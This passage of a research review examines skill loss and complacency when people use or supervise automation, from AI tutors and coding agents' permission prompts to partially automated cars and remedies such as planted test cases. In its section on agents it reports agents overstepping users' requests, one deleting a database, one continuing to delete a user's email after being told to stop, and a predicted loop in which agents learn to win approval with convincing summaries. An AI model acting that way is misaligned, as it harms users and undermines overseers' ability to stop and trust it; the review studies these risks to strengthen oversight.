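The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 per cent. The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. To test whether asking for explanations protects learning, an experiment would have to assign people to each style.

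This trial measured never-skilling, over about an hour. The participants had never used the library, so they had no skill with it to lose, although Lenharo's article presents the trial as evidence that skills are eroding. The trial also doesn't show what happens over months, when a programmer who learned little on the first day might pick up the rest. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from newer tools such as AI agents, which can do a whole task without the user having to think of a question.

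Keeping people from using AI was also difficult. In the first pilot, about 35 per cent of those who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and in the second, about 25 per cent did, despite stricter warnings. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and use screen recordings to make sure people followed the rules. An employer or school that asks people to practise without AI may have similar trouble.

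### School students with a maths chatbot

A much larger trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), found a similar problem among nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The trial ran in about fifty classrooms over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

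Some students practised maths problems in the ordinary way, while others had one of two tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4. One tool worked like the standard ChatGPT and would supply answers, and the other was a tutor that encouraged students to work through the problem. All the students then took an exam without AI.

| Type of help during practice | Practice score, compared with students without AI | Exam score, compared with students without AI |
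|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

These are relative differences, so if students who had practised without AI scored 60 out of 100 on the exam, those who had practised with the chatbot would have scored about 50. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that students used the chatbot as a "crutch" during practice.

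The guided tutor prevented most of this harm. Students who used it scored more than twice as well in practice as students without AI, but no better on the exam. The practice scores alone would have made both tools look very successful.

Like the programming trial, this one measured never-skilling. The students who used the chatbot learned less new material than their classmates, rather than forgetting maths they already knew. The trial covered about 15 per cent of the year's maths curriculum and used a model from 2023, so the 17 per cent figure may not apply to other subjects or newer tools. The trial does show that the design of an AI tool matters, because both tools used the same underlying model.

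### When people keep what they learned

AI can also help people learn. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer-support workers at one company (Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2025). An AI assistant that suggested replies while they talked to customers helped them resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. New and less skilled workers gained the most.

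When the assistant stopped working, as it sometimes did, workers who had been using it kept some of their gains. The less experienced ones had also begun to communicate more like the company's best performers. The workers had apparently learned from the suggestions, although the outages were not a planned test and do not show how long the gains would last.

Tsipursky suggests these workers learned because they got feedback. They could adapt a suggested reply, see how the customer responded and use what worked in the next conversation. A student who copies a finished answer skips the step the exercise was meant to teach. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the two studies also involved different people, tasks and kinds of AI.

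Some trainee doctors may also benefit from AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study looked back at the work of only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

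In other studies, the benefits of AI ended when people stopped using it. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's writing, but they did no better on later tasks without it. Wiles and colleagues found much the same among consultants without technical training who used AI for data science. They compared the AI to an "exoskeleton", which makes the wearer stronger only while they have it on. People in these studies could do as much without AI as before, so the results are not evidence of deskilling.

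### Can people still catch the AI's mistakes?

Someone who supervises an AI has to be able to work without it, and also to notice when it is wrong while it is on and seems to be working. Most of these studies did not test the second skill. The Polish doctors knew when the AI was off, as did the students in their exam. This is like testing whether a driver can still drive an ordinary car. The danger in the motorway example is that the driver does not realise they need to take over.

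| Study | What it can show | Did people have to catch an AI's mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Deskilling or a temporary drop, but not which | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Whether a change lasts after the AI has gone | No |
| Shen and Tamkin | Never-skilling | Partly: the quiz included faulty code |
| Bastani and colleagues | Never-skilling | Not in the exam |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Skill gained with AI | No |

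People in experiments often follow wrong advice. Tsipursky describes an experiment in which 758 management consultants worked with or without AI. On 18 tasks within the AI's abilities, those with AI worked faster and produced better answers. On another task, which the researchers chose because the AI would handle it badly, those with AI were 19 per cent less likely to reach the right answer.

Doctors make the same kind of error. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on AI and diagnosis, including experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In one trial, wrong advice misled even doctors trained in how to use AI.

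These are cases of automation bias, and they do not show that anyone had lost a skill. The consultants could presumably have solved the problem as well as their colleagues without the AI. Lost skill could make the bias worse, though, because a person who no longer knows how to do a task is less able to recognise a bad answer. The programming trial is weak evidence for this, since the AI users did worst on the questions about finding errors.

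To test this directly, researchers would have to follow people through months of using AI and then see whether they catch its mistakes in time. For colonoscopy, they could show doctors recorded procedures in which the AI fails to mark some growths, once before the doctors start using AI and again a year later. A comparison group that worked without AI that year would watch the same recordings. If the AI users came to miss more of the unmarked growths than the comparison group, the researchers could switch off the AI and retest those doctors over several weeks. A quick recovery would suggest that they had been paying less attention, while a slow one would suggest that they had lost skill.

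## Do people who supervise AI agents stop checking?

Programmers who use AI agents have to catch the agent's mistakes while it works. A coding agent such as Claude Code can show a permission prompt, which asks the user for approval before the agent runs a command or changes a file. Nearly all of these actions are harmless, but occasionally one would delete something valuable or publish something private, and the user has to spot it.

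According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), prompts can require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. If a programmer saw 100 prompts a day and one in 1,000 were dangerous, a dangerous one would come up about once every two working weeks, after about 1,000 harmless ones.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic tested how well people supervise AI agents in a study it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

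Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected the dangerous command. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that judges whether an action is safe, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human review to the classifier would have stopped very few extra commands. Together, the two would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. The testers rejected about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed, perhaps because the missed commands looked less dangerous.

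Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They rejected about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the vigilance decrement, but fading attention cannot be the main problem, because testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. Mackworth's volunteers did far better in their first half-hour, but they knew what to look for and had nothing else to do. The testers were also writing code, and participants in the gauge experiment had other tasks too.

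People do much better when they are looking for danger and find it often. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approve or reject an agent's commands against the clock. About 34 per cent of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them. Players missed 11.7 per cent of the most obviously destructive commands. Wauters notes that threats are far rarer in real work and that the players knew the game was testing them.

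The 13.6 per cent figure may not apply to programmers working on their own projects. Testers had nothing to lose in a test environment, so they might have approved a command they recognised as dangerous. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study cannot show whether some people are consistently better than others at catching dangerous commands.

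The fall from 17 to 5 per cent may also partly reflect which testers reached the later prompts. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, and testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, since it used the results to justify making the classifier the default for many customers. The study also tested people's ordinary responses to approval prompts rather than careful review. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and warned that someone who carefully checks every action might do better without the classifier. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, but the results from the 1,053 testers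 give little reason to expect that an ordinary approval prompt will make people do so carefully.

### What users approve and reject

In normal use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures. This alone does not show that they have stopped checking, because if only one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. It is more worrying that testers rejected only 5 per cent of dangerous prompts late in a session, close to the 3 per cent of ordinary prompts that users reject. Testers and users are different groups, but the similar rates suggest that by late in a session, the content of a command had little effect on the decision to approve it.

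Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of those using Claude Code from the command line had created standing rules that let it run certain commands without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 a prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt does not show what the script contains. The reports leave out mistakes that users caught in time.

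Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, using another AI model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. But users chose which to use, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

The problem extends beyond Anthropic. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of five commercial agents, concludes that their reliance on users' approval creates a high risk of fatigue, which makes people more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much access. In an experiment by Yan, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, during which it went beyond what they had asked for. *Let the Agent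 Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that people explicitly approved most of this overreach when the agent asked.

### Is attention disappearing or moving?

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, 13 times the rate at which they reject individual actions. They may be saving their attention for the decisions that matter most. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, estimates that people make about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

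Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while plans give the reviewer much more information. But a high rejection rate for plans does not show that users would notice a dangerous one, since people also reject plans when they change their minds or prefer another approach.

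Experienced users also supervise differently from beginners. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent ran without any manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and the next. Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. On this reading, experienced users stop approving every step but watch the work and intervene when it goes wrong, which is a better use of their attention.

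The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, pointing out that experienced users grant agents more freedom without intervening much more often. Interruptions would probably rise even if people paid no more attention, because once approval prompts are off, users can no longer correct the agent by rejecting an action, and interrupting is the main way to correct it before it finishes.

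An agent working for an experienced user may also do more in each turn. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, an instruction led to about five actions when the user seemed new to the task and 12 when the user seemed expert. If those figures applied to the users in the February study, beginners would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users about 0.75 times. The two studies define experience differently, so this only illustrates how interruptions per turn can rise while interruptions per action fall.

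People most often interrupted the agent to give it missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). These reasons have little to do with danger, so an experienced user might interrupt often and still miss a destructive command.

Even when experts do concentrate on the important decisions, they may follow the agent. In a randomised trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), 50 professional analysts studied a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommended a policy. Each of four analytical decisions had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. When they later explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. The trial shows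 that a person can take part in every major decision without adding much independent judgement. This was not automation bias in the strict sense, because neither option was wrong.

Whether skipping a prompt is complacent depends on how rare dangerous prompts are and how much harm they could do. If reading a prompt properly takes 30 seconds and one in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who misses nothing spends about eight hours finding each dangerous one. That is clearly worthwhile to prevent the loss of a company's database, but not the loss of a temporary file. Users therefore have good reason to ignore many prompts, but they need some way to recognise the few they should read properly.

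Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, and their results suggest that users do try to make this distinction. They found that people adjust their scrutiny to the risk of an action and the importance of the task, but also to time pressure and trust in the agent. They advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue. Some of the attention users withdraw probably moves to more important decisions and some is simply lost, but no one can tell from approval records how much of each is happening.

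### Checking the work but missing the fault

People can also miss a mistake after really trying to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a set of automatic checks in two, and contained a silent defect (a fault the checks did not detect) in the other two. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

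Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent). One silent defect was in code that added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this fault, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got with each defect.

| Stage | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
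| Participant did more than the required checks | 65 |
| Participant checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| The check produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two without following all of these stages. Almost everyone did some extra checking, but the most common failure was not checking anything relevant. Many people just reran an example or asked the agent to review its own work. In five cases, people had evidence of a fault in front of them but did not recognise it.

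Participants usually didn't know they had missed a defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of 43 missed defects (79 per cent). Like the drivers in the Macquarie University simulator, they had little reason to check more carefully.

Programming skill seems to have helped. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57 per cent of silent defects, intermediate ones 39 per cent and beginners 17 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, so using them a lot may not teach people to supervise them. However, the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty, with participants fixing 75 per cent of the easiest and 8 per cent of the hardest.

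A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. This fits the idea that a single success can restore trust, but the second result comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

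Feedback on what they had missed may have helped more. Halfway through the study, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28 per cent of silent defects before seeing these results and 51 per cent afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they got better at recognising faults. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from realising that the study contained traps.

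### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that, because of how current agents are designed, supervising them damages the abilities that supervisors need.

Their argument starts with the supervisor's workload. Users have to do their own work while judging whether the agent's actions are correct and safe. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. They may assume, for instance, that the agent will do exactly what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Like Bainbridge's operators, they also get less practice and gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge the results.

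Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself. Developers may use people's approvals to train agents or measure their success. If tired users approve work that merely looks convincing, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes it even easier for users to approve without checking. This could happen without any developer intending it, because the agent is rewarded for getting approval instead of for doing correct work.

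The evidence about agents is strongest on workload and shortcuts. It includes interviews with developers who use coding agents, developers' own accounts of tedium and lost attention, and Anthropic's remarks about approval fatigue. These sources show that users are familiar with the problem, but not how many mistakes it causes. The study of 1,053 testers and *Looks Fine to Me* provide some of the missing measurements, although both cover only single sessions.

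The evidence for lasting damage is much less direct. Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies of other kinds of AI and on older automation research, including Endsley and Kiris's experiment. They also cite a study that found reduced connectivity between brain regions in people writing essays with a chatbot. Those people were not supervising an agent, and lower connectivity while using a tool does not show that they had lost an ability. The feedback loop is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

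They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the work is under way. They also expect agents to improve too quickly for people to keep up. *Looks Fine to Me* gives each side some support. Experience with agents did not by itself make people better supervisors, but people improved after seeing what they had missed.

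Measurements so far show that people supervising agents pay too little attention or check the wrong things, but not that supervision has made them less skilled. The tester who approves a dangerous command after 50 prompts might catch the same command the next morning. Finding out whether programmers lose skill would require testing the same people over months.

### How far does the comparison with driving hold?

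People supervise an agent either by answering its prompts or by letting it run and checking its work along the way or afterwards. Both differ from driving a Level 2 car in important ways.

| | Driver of a Level 2 car | Person answering an agent's prompts | Person letting an agent run |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts them to check | Nothing, if the car has missed the hazard | A request before an action, whether or not it is dangerous | Nothing, unless the agent asks or something visibly fails |
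| Time to decide | Often a few seconds | As long as they like | Until the action takes effect |
| Can they undo the harm? | No | They can prevent it by refusing | Often, if they notice and have a copy |

Drivers and reviewers are most alike in why they stop paying attention. Both see a machine succeed repeatedly, have other things they would rather do, and usually find nothing when they check. Both also sometimes fail to act on a problem they have seen, like the Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle they were watching and the programmers who saw evidence of a fault but did not act on it.

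The biggest difference from the motorway example is time. The driver has only seconds to react, but an agent waiting for approval does nothing until the user answers, so a tester could have spent ten minutes studying the dangerous command. Slow reactions therefore cannot explain the low rejection rate, and giving reviewers more time would not necessarily help.

A permission prompt is also much less informative than a Level 3 car's take-over request. The request signals that something needs the driver's attention, while a prompt that appears before every command does not. A driver who had to approve every small steering correction would probably soon start approving them automatically too.

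When a user lets the agent run, the time pressure can return, as with the database that an agent deleted in nine seconds. Noticing the problem may not be enough either. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, an AI safety specialist at Meta, saw her agent deleting her email in February 2026 and told it to stop. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer because she could not stop it from her phone.

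Most of what agents do is easier to reverse than a car crash. Anthropic's February study examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built, and estimated that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible. An AI model made these judgements, often without seeing the wider system. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take eight that nobody can undo. Many of these would be harmless, such as sending a customer a correct email.

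Being able to undo a mistake helps only if someone finds it. A driver who fails to notice a stopped van finds out within seconds, but a programmer who approves the faulty refund code may see nothing wrong. Correcting the code might take a minute, but by the time a customer complains, the company could have been sending out wrong bills for months.

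## What keeps people alert and able to step in?

A remedy is likely to work only if it addresses the cause of the failure. An alert, for example, can restore attention, but it cannot correct misplaced trust or bring back a lost skill.

### Alerts that become harder to ignore

Driver monitoring systems, such as Ford's, give increasingly insistent alerts to a driver who seems inattentive. Some also lock drivers out of the automation to discourage them from ignoring the alerts.

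The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates these systems. Its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) sets these deadlines for the top rating on alerts and emergency procedures:

| Time since the driver disengaged | What the car must have done |
|---|---|
| 10 s | Given two kinds of alert, such as a light and a sound |
| 20 s | Added a third kind, such as a vibration, or begun an emergency slowdown |
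| 35 s | Begun an emergency slowdown |

The car must also call for help during the emergency and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive once the driver has taken over. Because these deadlines are long, they help a driver who has fallen asleep more than one who looks away for five seconds just as a stopped van comes into view.

IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* lists 14 systems from model years 2021 to 2024, with one rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Ford's BlueCruise was rated poor overall but got the top mark for attention reminders, even though a 0.2-second glance at the road could reset the timer for them. A test of how soon alerts follow when a driver disengages can miss this weakness, because a driver who keeps glancing up never triggers them.

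Euro NCAP's 2026 criteria deal with repeated glances more directly, by counting a driver as distracted after 10 seconds of looking away in any 30. Under the *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (Euro NCAP, 2026), a single look away of three to four seconds also counts as distraction. Cars also earn points if their collision warnings or automatic brakes act at least 0.2 seconds earlier for a distracted driver. A car at 70 mph travels only about 6 metres in that time, but earlier braking helps even if the driver never notices an alert.

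Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) adds the principle that the more a car assists, the more it must keep the driver engaged. A car that scores higher on assistance than on driver engagement gets only the lower score. But the protocol lets a car wait longer before warning a driver who is using assistance, for example 4.5 seconds instead of 3, as long as it keeps the normal timing in some demanding conditions.

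Euro NCAP gives four bonus points to a car that locks the driver out for the rest of the journey after three distractions within 30 minutes. The lockout is optional, because a car can reach the maximum score for detecting distraction without it.

### What drivers learn from alerts

Drivers may learn to satisfy a monitoring system without paying more attention to the road. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts. The car monitored drivers only by sensing force on the steering wheel. It first showed a flashing light and a message, then added sounds if the driver did not respond.

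| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers together | 9 | 1 |

Drivers triggered more alerts but let far fewer of them escalate. By the fourth week, they also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned how long they could do other things before the car took stronger action.

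The evidence that the drivers watched the road less is weaker. In the seconds around first-stage alerts, the share of time they looked away from both the road and the car's screen rose by 9 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. But the share spent looking at the screen fell by 8 points, so the share left for the road can hardly have changed. The fall in lockouts is also weak evidence, because one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

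Drivers probably learned the wrong lesson from the sensor, which was to respond to an alert by nudging the wheel. In about half of the first-stage alerts for which the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel, so holding it was not enough to prevent the alert. Camera-based monitoring avoids this problem.

Mueller and colleagues had no comparison group driving without alerts, so their study cannot show whether the alerts were better than no alerts. It also did not measure crashes. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that a companion study linked a Volvo system to more distraction in all three groups of drivers.

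Lockouts have drawbacks for drivers who are used to the help. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes a survey in which about 40 per cent of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had at some point switched off and would not come back on. Some had confused a temporary suspension with a lockout, and a penalty that drivers do not recognise is unlikely to change their behaviour.

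Even with perfect eye monitoring, drivers could still trust the automation too much, like the Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle they were watching.

### Short returns to manual control

A machine can also keep people attentive by occasionally giving the task back to them. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, with three half-hour sessions in the same kind of flight simulation as the gauge experiment.

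After 40 minutes, everyone in one group had to monitor the gauges themselves for ten minutes before the computer took over again. In a second group, only those who had been catching too few of the computer's failures had to do this. In the comparison groups, the computer monitored the gauges throughout.

All groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes caught significantly more failures afterward than before, even though the computer had taken over again. The manual period may have restored the habit of looking at the gauges.

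People gained this benefit by working without automation for ten minutes in 90, or about 11 per cent of the time. The experiment was too short to show how often they would need another manual period. If the benefit fades within an hour or two, a person who supervises a machine all day would need several manual periods.

Each handover from car to driver carries some risk, because the driver's steering can take a while to settle, as it did in the Leeds simulator. A car should therefore return control only on a quiet stretch of road, and with notice.

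Sharing the work continuously between person and machine avoids abrupt handovers. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), drivers used to a system that stays on when they steer a little are more willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations than drivers used to one that switches off. But the two groups own different cars, so they may have differed before they bought them.

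### Planted test cases

Airport baggage screeners look for weapons that almost never appear. To keep them searching, many airports use software that inserts false images of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. The software tells screeners immediately when they have spotted a false image, and also tells them when they have missed one.

Experiments on how rarity affects searching support this technique. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and are more willing to decide that nothing is there.

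In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to reduce these misses. Most failed, but people missed fewer targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback on every error. They kept doing well for a time after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

The rise in misses came mostly from people becoming less willing to report a target, rather than less able to see one. Planted cases can restore that willingness, but people who report more targets also raise more false alarms. At an airport, false alarms mean more bag searches and longer queues. Real bombs are also so rare that it is hard to find out whether planted images help screeners catch them.

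The same method could work for AI agents' permission prompts. Anthropic planted one dangerous command per session to measure how well testers reviewed prompts, but a company could plant them regularly and tell users what they had missed. If one real prompt in 1,000 were dangerous and the company added one harmless test for every 50 prompts, users would see a dangerous-looking command about 20 times as often. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed more silent defects after seeing which ones they had missed, which suggests that feedback matters as well as frequency.

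People may learn to recognise planted cases, or learn to find only the kinds of fault that those cases contain. For drivers, the technique is confined to simulators and test tracks, because planting a hazard such as a stopped van on a motorway would be unsafe.

### Why a failure teaches more than a warning

Warnings have done little to correct people's trust in machines, as the crashes among Volvo's trained drivers showed.

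In a study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. During training, everyone was warned that the aid could be wrong, but only some saw it give wrong diagnoses. Those who had seen it fail later checked significantly more of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, though still not all of them.

A warning and a failure probably affect people differently because people decide how much to check largely from what happened when they checked before. Someone who is told that an aid can fail, and then sees it succeed 50 times, has 50 experiences suggesting that checking is a waste of effort, while someone who has caught it in a mistake has at least one in which checking was useful. The person who caught the mistake also knows what a wrong diagnosis looks like, which people can't learn from a general warning.

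Participants who followed a wrong diagnosis had tended to check less, so more checking should prevent some errors. But the experiment was too small to establish that the training prevented errors.

The effect may also be short-lived. Some of the Volvo drivers whose car had drifted out of its lane still hit the obstacle 15 minutes later. People probably need to see failures from time to time, and of more than one kind, because a driver who has seen a car drift out of its lane has not learned that it does not respond to stopped vehicles.

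Training with failures can also make people trust a machine too little. If a machine fails in one case out of 10,000 but trainees see it fail in one out of five, they may waste time checking it or stop using it. Trainers can reduce this risk by telling trainees how rare the failures are and showing them the conditions that cause them.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

People who read a machine's answer first may never work out their own. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. In an online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose how to replace an ingredient to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of which were wrong.

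In one design, participants made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their mind. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation.

Taken together, the three designs significantly reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions. Showing an explanation alongside the answer was less effective, perhaps because people trust the AI more when it gives an explanation, even if they don't read it closely.

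Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. This is a serious obstacle for commercial products, because users can switch to a competitor or turn the feature off. People who enjoy mental effort also benefited more from the designs than people who do not, so the designs may be least helpful to those most inclined to accept whatever the machine suggests.

Deciding first can also make people ignore good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. If the AI is usually better than the person, deciding first could cause more errors than it prevents.

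The method therefore suits important, infrequent decisions where a person has knowledge to contribute. The analysts who chose an AI agent's preferred option 86 per cent of the time could have written down their own choice before reading its arguments. A programmer who faces 100 permission prompts a day could not reasonably do this for each one.

### How often should people practise?

A person who has lost a skill has to practise it without the machine. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes two US rules that set a minimum amount of recent practice. Airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. A reactor operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision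 before returning to normal duty.

These minimums do not guarantee skill. The long-haul first officers in *Flying the Needles* averaged 2.4 landings a month, or about seven in 90 days, more than twice the US minimum for airline pilots. Yet long-haul pilots flew much less accurately than short-haul pilots. Reactor operators also have to pass an annual test and rehearse specified emergencies, often on a simulator. This is a better safeguard, because even three months of normal shifts may include no emergency.

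An organisation could instead choose the interval by measuring how quickly a skill fades. Suppose that people lose half of what they gained in training every *H* months, and that they must keep at least a share *r* of it. If they lose the same proportion each month, the longest safe gap between practice sessions is

gap = *H* × log₂(1/*r*).

In the 2025 meta-analysis of skills involving physical movement, *H* is about 6.5 months for accuracy. At that rate, people would need to practise about once a month to keep 90 per cent of their gains, and about once every two months to keep 80 per cent. After 90 days without practice, they would have kept about 73 per cent.

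These intervals only illustrate the method. The meta-analysis averages many skills that fade at different rates, so an organisation would have to measure *H* for each skill it needs. An experienced pilot may also forget more slowly than a recent trainee, so the organisation should set the interval by the people who forget fastest. An interval based on the average would leave half the staff below the standard.

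The main drawback is the time these measures take. The reactor rule requires 56 to 60 hours a quarter, and people working by hand are usually slower than the machine. Simulators cost money but let people practise emergencies safely. According to a review that Gan and Gan cite, simulation with deliberate practice has taught some specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training.

### Keeping enough skill for when the checker fails

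Even an organisation that understands skill loss may decide to let it happen. Gan and Gan model an organisation in which people and an automated checker look for errors together. They call people's ability to find errors without the checker "verification capacity". As long as the checker works, improving it leaves fewer errors for skilled people to catch, so the organisation gains less from paying for their practice.

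| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker catches the most errors on ordinary days but the fewest when the checker breaks down. These figures come from the model, which assumes the organisation knows when the checker has failed, so the results could be worse if it fails silently.

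Gan and Gan propose that organisations set a minimum level of unaided detection and keep enough skill to meet it until help arrives. If a share *q* of skill survives each period and new training takes *L* periods to have any effect, then

starting skill ≥ required skill ÷ *q*^(*L* − 1).

If people keep 90 per cent of their skill each period and training takes four periods, they need to start with 1.37 times the required skill. A promise to retrain people after a failure is therefore not enough, because they need the extra skill before the failure happens.

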